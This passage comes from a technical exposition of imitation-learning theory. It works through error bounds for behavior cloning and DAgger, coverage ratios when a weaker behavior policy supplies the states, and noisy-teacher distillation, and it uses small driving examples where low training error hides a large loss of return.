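So low training loss on the pooled data carries over to driving on the road here, provided some policy can achieve it. Bagnell says that either the pooled data become too hard to fit or one of the learners imitates the teacher well. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss function (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) or another no-regret procedure. Neural networks don't generally meet that condition, although DAgger often works well with them.

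Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. They trained a linear controller on about 1,000 examples, or one lap, per round. Ordinary BC did not improve with more laps, because a human expert's laps are much alike. Bagnell says the kart fell off three to four times per lap with BC. He also notes that BC's error on held-out data was close to its training error, so overfitting was not the problem. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

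In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against one, a position the planner never reached. DAgger's player eventually learned to free itself and covered about 3,000 units of stages that average 4,200 to 4,300. On handwriting recognition, where earlier predictions affect only a small part of each input, DAgger raised the share of correct characters only from 83.6 to 85.5 percent.

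### How many recorded drives BC needs

The bound H²ε takes ε as given. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, calculated how small ε becomes with N recordings of the expert. They assume a finite set of |S| states, where a label in one state gives no information about the others. The expert's policy may also change from step to step. The learner copies the expert wherever it has a label for that state at that step, and otherwise it may take any action.

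Consider a state that the expert reaches at step t with probability p. All N recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. On average, it therefore adds at most

p × (1 − p)^N

to the error at that step. The product is largest when p is about 1/N, and it never exceeds 4/(9N). Common states contribute little because the recordings almost certainly contain them, and very rare states contribute little because the expert hardly ever reaches them. Summing over all states gives an expected ε of at most 4|S|/(9N), and the H²ε bound turns this into

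J(π*) − E[J(π̂)] ≤ (4/9) × |S| × H² / N

With 1,000 states and 100 decisions per episode, this bound falls to 1 out of a possible 100 after about 4.4 million recorded episodes.

The calculation uses the expert's distribution twice. The factor p is the probability that the expert visits the state, and (1 − p)^N is the probability that the data lack it. Because both depend on the same p, a state the expert visits often is unlikely to be missing from the data.

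Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the error bound of |S|H²/N by more than a constant factor, even if it can question the expert at every state it visits during N episodes. This limit applies to DAgger, even though DAgger asks about states of its own choosing.

Their environment has one common state, many rare states that each come up with probability 1/(N + 1), and a dead end that gives no reward. The expert's action leads to a new random state, and any other action leads to the dead end for the rest of the episode. At any given step, a rare state has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from N recordings, so a cloned policy meets an unfamiliar state with probability about 0.37 × |S|/N at each step. It then has to guess, and a wrong guess forfeits all the remaining reward.

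In this environment, a learner that can ask the expert what to do gains nothing by driving differently from the expert, because it then falls into the dead end, where the expert's answers are useless. It learns most by following every answer, which produces N ordinary expert drives.

In this environment u is close to H. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies problems in which u is smaller. According to Foster and colleagues' summary, asking the expert in those problems reduces the dependence on the horizon from H² to uH. For 100 decisions and u = 3, this is a reduction by a factor of about 33.

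A simulator can help even when querying the expert further does not. Rajaraman and colleagues give the learner an exact model of the environment and split the recordings into two halves. Their algorithm copies the expert at every state that appears in the first half. In the remaining states, it chooses actions that make its simulated visits match those in the second half. The gap falls to the order of |S|H^(3/2)/N, a reduction by a factor of about 10 for 100 decisions. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that the algorithm runs efficiently and that no method can improve on this dependence on H with three or more states.

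### Counting bad drives instead of bad decisions

Rajaraman's learner treats every state at every step as a separate problem. A neural network uses the same weights throughout the drive, so what it learns at step 5 also applies at step 500. Foster and colleagues show that BC with shared weights can avoid the second factor of H.

They assume realizability, which means that the set Π of candidate policies contains the target. The learner minimizes the log loss, the sum of log(1 / π(a | s)) over all recorded pairs. This is the standard loss for training language models. The probability that a policy π produces a recorded drive τ, meaning the full sequence of states and actions, is

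P_π(τ) = Pr(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × Pr(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

The environment's factors don't depend on π. Minimizing the log loss is therefore the same as choosing the policy that makes the recorded drives, taken whole, as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and its standard theory measures how close the result is to the truth by the *Hellinger distance*. The squared distance between two distributions P and Q over drives is

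D²(P, Q) = the sum, over all drives τ, of ( √P(τ) − √Q(τ) )²

D² is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no drive in common, though some papers halve it. Suppose the environment involves no chance, so that the instructor always produces the same drive, and the program reproduces it 90 percent of the time. Then D² is (1 − √0.9)² + 0.1, or about 0.103, which is close to the 0.1 probability that the program departs from her drive at all.

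With N recordings, maximum likelihood achieves the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

D²(P_π̂, P_π*) ≤ 2 × log(|Π| / δ) / N

For a target that always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues then prove that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4R × D²(P_π̂, P_π*)

where R is the largest possible return. H appears in neither formula. The proof follows the probability q that the program and the instructor disagree at least once in a drive:

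- If they never disagree, the returns are the same, and otherwise the program loses at most R. The gap is therefore at most R × q.
- It makes no difference to q whether the instructor or the program drives, since both are in the same states until they first disagree. The proof can therefore move from her states to the program's at no cost.
- When the target is deterministic, q is at most 4D².

The older bound multiplies by H because it sums the error over individual decisions. Suppose one drive in a thousand takes place in snow, and the program gets every decision wrong in snow and none elsewhere. Then ε is 0.001, and for H = 1,000 the bound H²ε is 1,000, the entire return. But the program can lose that return on only one drive in a thousand, so the true gap is at most 1.

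Combining the two formulas gives a gap of at most 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / N. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 drives, the gap is at most 1.4 percent of the largest return, however long the drives are.

The horizon can still enter through R or through log |Π|. If every step can earn 1, then R equals H. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, there are far more candidates and log |Π| is H times as large. For |S| states without any similarity between them, the bounds grow as follows, leaving out constants and the logarithm of the number of actions:

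| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Largest return fixed at 1 | \|S\| / N | \|S\| × H / N |
| Up to 1 per step | \|S\| × H / N | \|S\| × H² / N |

The bottom-right entry is the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, so the results agree.

In the left-hand column, DAgger loses its theoretical advantage over BC. Foster and colleagues construct problems with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which any method loses at least a constant times H/N, even if it can query the expert on the states it visits and a mistake adds at most 1 to the loss. BC already achieves that rate. In the right-hand column, querying the expert can still help, since DAgger's bound there has u in place of R.

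**Targets that choose at random.** Language models usually sample their next token, which makes them harder to copy than a deterministic policy. The main term in the bound becomes √(σ² log |Π| / N), where σ² measures how much the target's random choices affect its return. Halving the error then takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. When every step can earn a reward of 1, σ² can be as large as H². In the worst case, querying the expert doesn't help here either.

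For neural networks, these formulas give little numerical guidance. A network with a million 16-bit weights has up to 2^(16 million) settings, so log |Π| can be about 11 million, and the simple bound would then guarantee nothing with fewer than about 90 million drives. Experiments by Foster and colleagues are more informative. They cloned experts on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of the episodes and rescaling the return to the same range. For a given number of expert recordings, the gap was about the same at every length on the robot and slightly smaller for longer Atari games. Length also mattered little in text generation, although the pattern was less clear.

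Realizability is a strong assumption. It fails if a driver can see more than the camera does, or if a small model has to copy a much larger one. In continuous control, small errors in the actions can grow exponentially.

### A noisy expert

Engineers often find that on-policy distillation works better than BC on a teacher model's text, even when teacher and student have the same architecture and realizability is plausible. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose an explanation. The student should match a clean expert π*, but the only available teacher is a noisy version of it:

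π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) × π*(a | s) + η × ν(a | s)

At each step, the teacher takes the clean expert's action with probability 1 − η and otherwise samples an action from a noise distribution ν. This might describe a teacher whose training stopped early, or human text with typos and slips.

In offline learning, the engineer records the teacher driving. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed to come close to the clean expert can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), and that BC achieves the best possible rate. The growth is exponential in the horizon once η exceeds roughly 1/H. This holds even if the learner knows η and ν exactly. The learner can then find a policy whose noisy version drives like the noisy teacher, but its clean version may still differ from the clean expert in places that the noisy drives rarely reach.

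When each decision has a 5 percent chance of being noisy, only 0.6 percent of 100-decision drives contain no noisy action. If one bad action takes the car off the clean expert's route for good, few recordings show the end of that route, which explains the size of the factor.

For online learning, the student drives and the teacher, still noisy, labels each state the student reaches. The teacher's mistakes then affect the labels but no longer move the car. The number of rounds needed depends on what the learner knows. Let Δ be the gap it can tolerate, with returns scaled to a maximum of 1:

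- If η and ν are known, a form of on-policy distillation needs on the order of H² × log |Π| / (Δ² × (1 − η)²) rounds, which is optimal up to a factor of H.
- If they are unknown, the clean expert must be deterministic, ν may give no action a probability above ρ, and η must not be too large. Then log |Π| / (Δ × (1 − η(1 + ρ))²) rounds are enough up to a constant. This rate is optimal and doesn't depend on H.

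The teacher gives the clean action with probability at least 1 − η and any particular wrong action with probability at most ηρ. The margin 1 − η(1 + ρ) in the second formula is the difference between these two bounds, and when it is positive, the clean action is the most likely label. With η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the margin is 0.925 and noise raises the number of rounds by about 17 percent. The corresponding offline factor is about 190 for 100 decisions and over 30,000 for 200.

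Both online results assume that Π contains the clean expert. They also concern a specific kind of distillation, in which the student generates text as it will when deployed, for example by always choosing its most probable token, and the loss compares the teacher with a noisy version of the student. Common forms of on-policy distillation use the same policy to generate the text and to compute the loss. On sums of 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems, the new method did about as well as BC and standard distillation when the teacher had little noise, and much better when it had a lot.

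The 2024 theorem still holds, but this makes it useful in fewer practical cases. BC still copies a noisy teacher efficiently, and if the teacher's return is good enough, queries on the student's states may not help. But the noisy teacher may perform much worse than the clean expert. On a route of 100 decisions where any mistake ends the drive, a teacher with 5 percent noise could finish fewer than one drive in a hundred. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the exponential penalty can begin at a noise level of about one token in a thousand.

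### Who generated the training drives

All the favorable results above for recorded expert data assume that the policy the program copies also generated the training drives. Sriraman and colleagues drop this assumption in their offline case, where a noisy policy drives and the clean one is the target. But the recorded actions in that case are noisy too, whereas an instructor who annotates a novice's clips supplies clean labels, so the theorem doesn't give a rate for her data.

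The 2024 argument doesn't cover the annotated clips either. In the formula for P_π(τ), each new state follows from the action just before it, but in an annotated clip it follows from the novice's action rather than the instructor's label. So no policy, including the instructor's, produced that sequence of states and labels by driving. The engineer can still minimize the log loss on the clip, but the result is no longer a maximum-likelihood estimate of the distribution of the instructor's drives.

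## Error bounds when the behavior policy supplies the states

In the bound H²ε on the lost return, ε is the program's error on the instructor's states. An engineer who has only the novice's annotated clips can measure the error on the novice's states, written ε_β below. A low ε_β limits the loss only if the novice reaches the instructor's usual states often enough.

### From the novice's states to the instructor's

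Let e(s) be the probability that the program disagrees with the instructor in state s. Its error on the instructor's states is

ε_π* = the sum over states of d_π*(s) × e(s)

Multiplying and dividing each term by d_β(s) gives

ε_π* = the sum over states of d_β(s) × ( d_π*(s) / d_β(s) ) × e(s)

The fraction in the middle is a *density ratio*. It is 10 in a state that the instructor visits ten times as often as the novice. Its largest value over all states is the *coverage ratio*, C. Putting C in place of the fraction in every term can only increase the sum, and what remains is C × ε_β. So

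ε_π* ≤ C × ε_β

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C × H² × ε_β

The rest of the H²ε proof is unchanged, because the program's first mistake still happens in a state that the instructor reaches.

C is at least 1, since both distributions add up to 1, and it equals 1 only if they are the same. Suppose the novice now spends 4 percent of his time on motorways and the instructor spends 40 percent, but on each type of road both meet the same mix of states. The ratio is 10 on motorways and 0.6/0.96, or 0.625, on other roads, so C is 10. For the drive with 12,000 decisions and an error of one in 100,000, the bound rises from 1,440 to 14,400, which is more than the largest possible return and so guarantees nothing.

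How much of the factor C applies in practice depends on where the errors are. If an error of 1 percent is spread evenly over all states, it is 1 percent on the instructor's states too. But if all the errors are on motorways, the program must be wrong in a quarter of the novice's motorway states (0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01). Its error on the instructor's states is then 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percent, which is the full factor of 10. A program trained on few motorway examples will often be closer to the second case.

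If the novice never drives on a motorway, the ratio there is 0.4 divided by zero, so C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, even when ε_β is zero. C is a very strict measure because a single missing state makes it infinite, however rarely the instructor visits that state.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, suggest a relaxation in which the ratio has to be finite only on part of the states and actions, with a separate term for the rest. The same idea works for BC. Let q be the probability that one of the instructor's drives enters an uncovered state at any point, and let C′ be the largest ratio in the covered states. The program stays with the instructor until its first mistake, so that mistake can fall in an uncovered state on at most a share q of drives, and each such drive loses at most H:

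J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C′ × H² × ε_β + q × H

The extra term is 0.1 percent of the largest return if the uncovered state is a ferry ramp that the instructor uses on one drive in a thousand, and half of the largest return if it is the motorway, which she takes on half her drives.

It is also possible to avoid ratios altogether by assuming that the target acts almost like the behavior policy. A lemma of Brandfonbrener and colleagues limits how far apart two policies' state distributions can be. At each step, the difference is at most the difference at the step before plus whatever the latest actions add. If the instructor and the novice choose different actions with probability x, averaged over the novice's states, the lemma implies

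ε_π* ≤ ε_β + H × x

This bound holds even where C is infinite. But with 100 decisions per drive, a 1 percent difference in the actions already makes its right side larger than 1, so the bound is useful only for targets that barely improve on β.

For better targets, C can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In the earlier example with five junctions, the target reaches the end of the best route on every drive, while the novice reaches it on one drive in 100,000, so the ratio there is 100,000. With ten such junctions, it would be ten billion.

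### Going through the learner's states

The other proof for ordinary BC and DAgger bounds the gap by u × H × ε_own, where ε_own is the error on the program's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the instructor takes over afterwards. The same multiplication and division connects ε_own to the clips:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C_own × u × H × ε_β

Here C_own is the largest value of d_π̂(s) / d_β(s), the ratio of the program's visit frequency to the novice's. Spencer and colleagues prove a bound of this form for ordinary BC, with the expert's distribution in place of the novice's.

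With u = 50, C_own = 10 and an error of one in 100,000, the bound for the 12,000-decision drive is 60, far below the 14,400 from the bound through the instructor's states. But C_own depends on where the finished program drives, which no one knows before training. Two programs with the same error on the clips can have very different values of C_own. It may be small for a program that drifts within its lane and recovers, but it is infinite for one that turns into a side road the novice never used.

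The engineer could run the finished program and estimate C_own from the states it reaches. But this is no longer offline learning, and an engineer who can run the program can measure its return directly. To fix the ratio in advance, the engineer would have to assume that the novice's clips cover the states reached by every program that training might produce.

| States used in the proof | Ratio required | Bound on the gap | Is the ratio fixed before training? |
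|---|---|---|---|
| The target's | d_π* / d_β | C × H² × ε_β | Yes |
| The finished program's | d_π̂ / d_β | C_own × u × H × ε_β | No |
| Those of any candidate policy | The largest d_π / d_β over all candidates π | The row above, with this ratio | Yes, but it may be enormous |

In ordinary BC, if C_own is large, Spencer and colleagues' H²ε bound still holds, because their ε is measured on the expert's states. With the novice's clips, the fallback bound is C × H² × ε_β, which again requires the clips to cover the instructor's states.

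An engineer can't compute C or C_own from the clips alone. But C depends only on the two drivers and the roads, so the engineer can at least argue for a value before training. For example, someone who knows both drivers might estimate that the novice uses the motorway about a tenth as often as the instructor.

### The bound for return conditioning

Theorem 2 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues applies the same change of distribution to return conditioning, where the novice's own actions and returns define the target. Let π_f be the exact derived policy, which takes the novice's action probabilities given the requested return f(s). Let π̂_f be the trained network when it receives the same requests. With every reward between 0 and 1, the theorem gives

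J(π_f) − J(π̂_f) ≤ (C / α) × H² × √(2L)

- C is the coverage ratio for π_f, meaning the largest value of d_πf(s) / d_β(s).
- α is a lower limit on how common the requested return is. In every state, at least a share α of the behavior policy's returns must equal f(s). Theorem 1 required this only in the starting states.
- L is the average training loss with unlimited data. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct action probabilities and the network's, over the behavior policy's states and the returns that follow them. This divergence is the expected value of log(correct probability / network's probability) for actions drawn from the correct distribution, and it is zero when the two distributions agree.

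Brandfonbrener and colleagues give the mismatch described above as their reason for limiting C. Training minimizes L on states from β, but the return lost relative to π_f depends on errors in the states π_f visits.

The proof has four steps:

1. The lemma on state distributions bounds the gap by H² times the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, over the states of π_f.
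2. Changing from the states of π_f to those of β costs a factor of C.
3. The loss averages over all returns, but the program receives only one request in each state. That return accounts for at least a share α of the average, so the error at the requested return is at most 1/α times the error over all returns.
4. A standard inequality, Pinsker's, bounds the difference in action probabilities by √(2L).

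The annotated clips do not need step 3, because the instructor's label already gives the target's action in each state. With return conditioning, the error bound grows both because the novice rarely visits some states and because he rarely earns the returns that the engineer conditions on.

C and α are related. Suppose outcomes involve no chance, every drive starts in the same state, and the requested return falls by each reward received. The exact derived policy then reproduces the novice's drives that earned the requested return. If those are a tenth of his drives, no state can be more than ten times as common among them as in the whole collection, so C is at most 10. In general, C is at most one over the share of drives that earned the requested return. When that share is small, α is small and C can be large.

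The form of the theorem's bound is more useful than the values it gives. With C = 10, α = 0.1 and 100 decisions, L would have to fall to about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to guarantee a gap of at most 10 out of 100. Much of this looseness comes from the square root. A network that gives the correct action a probability of 0.99 in every state is wrong 1 percent of the time, but √(2L) is about 0.14, or 14 percent.

In a version for N recorded episodes, the gap is at most on the order of

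(C / α) × H² × ( √c × (log(|Π| / δ) / N)^(1/4) + √ε_approx )

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, c limits how much their log-probabilities can vary, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. ε_approx is the lowest loss any candidate can achieve. Because of the fourth root, halving the first term takes 16 times as many episodes. The second term doesn't depend on the number of episodes, and C multiplies it too.

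For top-fraction BC, the corresponding bound is C_ρ × H² × √(2L_ρ), with both C_ρ and L_ρ measured on the kept drives. This bound has no 1/α factor, but training can use only a fraction ρ of the drives. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compare their result with one for a dynamic-programming method, which needs nearly the same coverage of states and no condition on returns. Its assumptions about the value model are harder to interpret, but it avoids cases in which α shrinks exponentially with the horizon while the coverage of states stays the same.

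### A theorem without a coverage ratio

In their tutorial, Levine and colleagues bound the expected number of mistakes by a constant plus H²ε, which they describe in Theorem 2.1 as the best possible bound. It does not include C, although ε comes from the behavior policy's states.

The proof cites a theorem by Ross and colleagues in which ε is measured on the expert's states. If ε is measured on the novice's states instead, the first step of that argument fails, because a low ε does not limit the error in states that the instructor reaches but the novice does not.

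If the last 40 percent of a 12,000-decision drive is on a motorway that no clip shows, the program can make 4,800 mistakes even though H²ε is zero, so the constant would have to be at least 4,800. The tutorial does not define the constant. The theorem is false for a general behavior policy unless the constant can grow with H, and in that case it is trivially true, since no policy can make more than one mistake per step.

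No better bound is possible even when the behavior policy supplies the states, because that policy could be the expert. Examples by Ross and Bagnell show that the number of mistakes can then grow as H²ε. A weaker behavior policy can increase this worst-case number but not reduce it.

The tutorial's verbal explanation has the same gap. Levine and colleagues write that the learned policy may enter states far from its training data and keep making mistakes there. Since this can happen at any of the H steps and affect all later ones, they conclude that the error grows with H². In ordinary BC, ε limits how often this happens, but it doesn't with the novice's clips, because following the instructor's advice can itself lead the program to unfamiliar states.

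The theorem can be read more charitably, because Levine and colleagues say just before it that they will assume the dataset adequately covers the high-reward transitions. If that means a coverage ratio below some fixed number, the corrected bound is C × H² × ε, and the theorem is right about the growth with H and wrong only by a constant factor. In a footnote, they say that formally defining adequate coverage is an open problem, and that they knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that guarantees an offline method will find a near-optimal policy.

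The tutorial defines the missing quantity, the ratio d_π(s) / d_β(s), in a later section on estimating a policy's return from another policy's data, and notes that computing it exactly is generally intractable. The tutorial is mainly about reinforcement learning and uses the theorem only to warn about distribution shift. Restoring C strengthens that warning, so the error matters mainly to a reader who takes H²ε as a guarantee for data from a weak policy.

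### Covering one good policy

Rashidinejad and colleagues made the condition precise the following year. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the dataset in which the action a appears in state s. For a policy π, they define the coefficient C^π as the largest value of

d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

over all states and actions, where d_π(s, a) is how often π visits s and takes a there. They call this *single-policy concentrability*, and they write C* for its value when π is an optimal policy. Their environments have no fixed end. A discount factor γ below 1 gives later steps less weight in both the visits and the return, and 1/(1 − γ) plays roughly the role of H.

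A finite C* means that the data contain everything one good policy does. *Uniform* concentrability, an older and stronger condition, requires the largest C^π over all policies to be finite. For driving, this would require clips of every manoeuvre that any driver could perform, such as reversing along a motorway, whereas single-policy coverage requires only clips of the instructor's usual roads and choices. The data may also contain any amount of other driving, but C* rises as the useful clips become a smaller share of the collection.

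Guarantees under uniform coverage predate the tutorial, so its footnote must have been about weaker conditions. The idea of single-policy coverage also predates 2021, and Rashidinejad and colleagues trace it to papers from 2014 onwards. They say that only some online algorithms had guarantees under it at the time, and their contributions include one for an offline method.

That method is pessimistic about actions with little data. This helps, for example, in a single decision where the best action always earns 0.5 and each of many others earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the others appears once in the data and happens to earn 1, its average is higher than the best action's. Choosing the highest average can therefore fail badly even when more than 90 percent of the data shows the best action. The pessimistic method subtracts from each average a penalty proportional to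 1/√n for an action seen n times, so it penalizes the action seen once much more than the well-covered best action.

So an action with little data can't easily win by chance, and the data needn't cover every bad action well enough to show that it is bad. The method needs good coverage only of the policy it is supposed to match. Rashidinejad and colleagues build the same penalty into dynamic programming for longer problems. With S states and N recorded steps, the expected gap to the optimal policy is at most on the order of

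√( S × C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ × N) )

apart from logarithmic factors. This goes to zero as N grows whenever C* is finite, so a finite C* is the kind of sufficient condition that the footnote said was missing. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case than the order of

√( S × (C* − 1) / ((1 − γ)³ × N) ) + S / ((1 − γ)² × N)

When C* is 1, all the data come from the optimal policy, as in imitation of an expert. The first term then disappears, and the remaining error shrinks as 1/N. Larger values of C* cover learning from mixed data.

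Their ratio includes actions as well as states, because the method has to learn from recorded actions and rewards whether an action is good. Suppose the novice takes the ring road at a junction on 10 percent of drives and the target always takes it. If both reach the junction equally often, the state ratio there is 1, but the ratio for the state and action together is 10. If an instructor labels the clips, the data no longer has to include the target's actions, since she can write "take the ring road" on a clip where the novice went through town. Her labels don't change the state ratio, which is also 10 further along the ring road.

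Good coverage doesn't help BC if it copies the wrong actions. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider cloning the most common recorded action in each state, for problems with a single decision and C* between 1 and 2. For any such C*, there is a problem where this method loses at least C* − 1 in reward, however much data it has. With C* = 1.1 and a maximum reward of 1, that is a loss of 0.1. Even when most actions in the data are good, most of those in a few states can be bad. BC can use the good actions only if a person or an algorithm first picks them out, as relabeling and advantage weighting try to do.

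### Whole drives instead of single states

Only part of the whole-drive argument of Foster and colleagues carries over to this setting, so it does not by itself improve the C × H² × ε_β bound. Their inequality relating lost return to Hellinger distance holds for any program, whatever its training data. But they can guarantee a small distance only for a program trained on the instructor's own drives.

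Minimizing the log loss on annotated clips is still maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution of the instructor's labels on the novice's drives. If the candidate policies include the instructor's, the standard theory therefore bounds q_β, the probability that the program disagrees with her at least once on a new clip from the same novice. The bound is proportional to log |Π| / N and doesn't depend on the length of the clips.

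The difficulty comes in the next step, which switches freely between the instructor's drives and the program's. Foster and colleagues call this step perhaps the most critical. The novice drives in each clip, and his route may leave the instructor's long before she and the program disagree.

Changing from clips to the instructor's drives again requires a ratio, this time for complete sequences of states. Let C_seq be the largest value, over all sequences, of the instructor's probability of producing the sequence divided by the novice's. With R again the largest possible return,

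J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ R × C_seq × q_β

This bound has no explicit factor of H, but C_seq can be much larger than C. Suppose the instructor always drives in the left lane, and the novice is in the left lane with probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps, independently of the other steps. The single-state coverage ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The novice stays in the left lane for all 100 steps with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, so C_seq is about 38,000. For the single-state bound, the start of one clip and the end of another can together provide coverage. The whole-drive bound requires complete clips that look like the instructor's drives, and the chance of getting one usually falls exponentially with clip length.

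### When a low error is enough

The error bound multiplies ε_β by the coverage ratio C, so if C is finite, the bound goes to zero as ε_β does. Getting ε_β to zero requires enough clips and a model that can represent the instructor's policy.

With a finite number of states and a separate label for each, the cost of a weak behavior policy is simply more data. Suppose the instructor reaches a state at some step with probability p, and the novice reaches it at that step with probability at least p/C. All N clips miss it with probability at most (1 − p/C)^N. The calculation used earlier for recorded drives then gives

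J(π*) − E[J(π̂)] ≤ (4/9) × C × |S| × H² / N

With 1,000 states, 100 decisions and C = 10, reducing this bound to 1 takes 44 million clips, compared with 4.4 million of the instructor's own drives. Once the clips include every state she visits, with her label, the program behaves as she does and the difference between the distributions no longer matters. Seo and colleagues call it trivial when a policy can easily reach zero loss in every state. For their gridworld experiments, they chose a model that approximates the policy instead of a table with an entry for each state.

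When a model can't represent the target policy, the training states determine where it makes errors. Suppose the instructor keeps a distance of 25 metres from the car in front at 50 km/h and 50 metres at 100 km/h, but the model can learn only one distance for all speeds. Squared error is lowest at the average label. If 4 percent of the training states are at 100 km/h and the rest at 50 km/h, as in the novice's clips, the model learns to keep 26 metres. If 40 percent are at 100 km/h, as on the instructor's own drives, it learns 35 metres. Adding more of the novice's clips doesn't correct the difference, because their average label is still 26 metres.

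With a correct model, however, the error may be small even where there is no coverage and the coverage ratio is infinite. Suppose the model makes distance proportional to speed, as it is for this instructor, so the program has to learn only the constant. Clips at 50 km/h are enough to learn that the constant is half a metre per km/h, and the program then keeps 50 metres at 100 km/h on a motorway, even though none of its training clips show one.

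*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a general result of this kind for ordinary prediction problems. "Well-specified" means that the model class contains the truth. For a large set of such problems, maximum likelihood on the training distribution alone gives an error in use on the order of

Tr( I_T × I_S⁻¹ ) / n

where n is the number of examples and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S and I_T are the *Fisher information* matrices for the training distribution and the distribution in use, which measure how precisely data from each would determine the model's parameters. In the example with one constant, and with equally noisy labels at every speed, the information is proportional to the square of the speed. The expression is then (100/50)² / n, or 4/n, so the squared error on the motorway is about four times that on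 ordinary roads. The same analysis includes a matching lower bound, which shows that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Weighting the examples by a density ratio is less efficient in this setting. It becomes useful when the model class doesn't contain the truth, as with the single distance for all speeds.

This theorem concerns separate predictions, so applying it to driving still requires a step from prediction error to lost return. But it explains why C can be far too pessimistic. The relevant quantity for BC is the largest ratio, over the candidate policies, of the error on the instructor's states to the error on the novice's. This ratio can replace C in the bound and is never larger than C. It is small for a simple, correct rule. A flexible network allows many policies that match every clip but differ on the motorway, so the ratio can be infinite for the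 class as a whole. Training may still happen to select a policy that works there.

The engineer can't use the clips to check whether a simple rule is correct at speeds missing from them. The clips at 50 km/h look the same whatever distance the instructor keeps at 100 km/h, so the program keeps 50 metres at that higher speed even if the instructor keeps 70.

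## Small worked problems in which low training error misleads

The bounds in the last section limit how much return the learner can lose, but the actual loss may be far smaller. With only a few states, one can calculate it exactly. In the four problems below, every label is correct and the learner's error on the data is low or zero, yet it can lose much of the return. The remedy depends on the cause:

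| Problem | Error on the data | Return lost | Does more of the same data help? | Do density-ratio weights help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data rarely show a decisive state | 0.5% | 5 of 10 | Depends on why the learner errs there | Depends on why the learner errs there |
| β never takes a branch | 0 | 8 of 10 | No | No |
| β rarely completes a path | 0 on the training set | Half, if the data miss the end | Yes, but it may take a huge amount | No |
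| The model is too simple | 10% | 9 of 10 | No | Yes, the loss falls to 1 of 10 |

### A decisive state that the data rarely show

Seo and colleagues adapt an example from Ross and Bagnell in which the lost return is exactly H²ε. A driving version has three states: a fork where every drive begins, a main road and a side road. In each state, the correct action earns 1 and leads to the main road, while the wrong action earns 0 and leads to the side road. A drive has 10 decisions, so the target policy, which always takes the correct action, earns 10.

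At the fork, the learner takes the main road or the side road with equal probability. It always acts correctly on the main road and earns 10. If it takes the side road, it always chooses the wrong action there, so it never leaves and earns 0. Its average return is therefore 5, and the performance gap is also 5 because the ideal policy earns 10.

| | Fork | Main road | Side road |
|---|---|---|---|
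| Learner's error | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Share of the target's steps | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Share of the learner's steps | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Share of the training data | 1% | 99% | 0 |

On the target's states, the error ε is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and H²ε is 100 × 0.05 = 5, which equals the true gap. On the training data, the error is only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and multiplying it by H² gives 0.5, a tenth of the true gap. The coverage ratio is 0.1/0.01 = 10, and including it in the bound gives 10 × 100 × 0.005 = 5, which again equals the true gap.

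If the fork makes up only 0.1 percent of the data, the error on the data falls to 0.0005 and the bound without C falls to 0.05, but the learner still loses 5.

The fork could be this rare in the dataset if the camera usually started recording after the driver had passed it. Complete recordings of 10-step drives could not cause this shortage. Every drive visits the fork exactly once, so the fork would make up 10 percent of the data whoever was driving.

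A behavior policy can cause nearly the same problem if we add one more decision. Suppose each drive now begins in a car park with two exits. The instructor's exit leads to the fork and earns 1, while the other leads straight to the main road and earns nothing. The novice uses the instructor's exit on one drive in ten, but in every other respect drives as the instructor does. The learner chooses the instructor's exit but still tosses a coin at the fork.

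Its error on the novice's states is then 0.1/11 × 0.5, or about 0.0045. Multiplying by H² gives 0.55, while the gap is still 5. C is again 10, so the corrected bound is 5.5. The novice himself loses only 0.9 per drive, so a policy with low error on his data can still lose much more than he does.

The missing label on the side road also contributes to the gap. If the learner took the right action there, it would return to the main road after one mistake, and the gap would be 0.5 instead of 5. Data from a clumsier novice who sometimes took the side road would have included that label.

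The example doesn't specify why the learner errs at the fork. The fork may be missing from a small dataset, which happens 37 percent of the time with 100 training states drawn at random. More data would then help. If the model can't represent the right action at the fork along with those elsewhere, the weights on the training states matter instead. The remaining problems separate these causes.

### A branch the behavior policy never takes

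Suppose a drive has 10 decisions, and the first is whether to take the motorway or go through town. The instructor takes the motorway, which earns 1, and then faces nine different motorway states. In each, one of two actions earns 1 and continues the drive, and the other ends it. She always chooses correctly, so she earns 10 in total. The novice always goes through town and earns 0.5 at each of the 10 steps, for a total of 5.

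The engineer has a million annotated clips of the novice. The program learns to take the motorway at the start and matches the instructor's choices everywhere in town. Its error is zero on the training clips and on any held-out clips from the novice.

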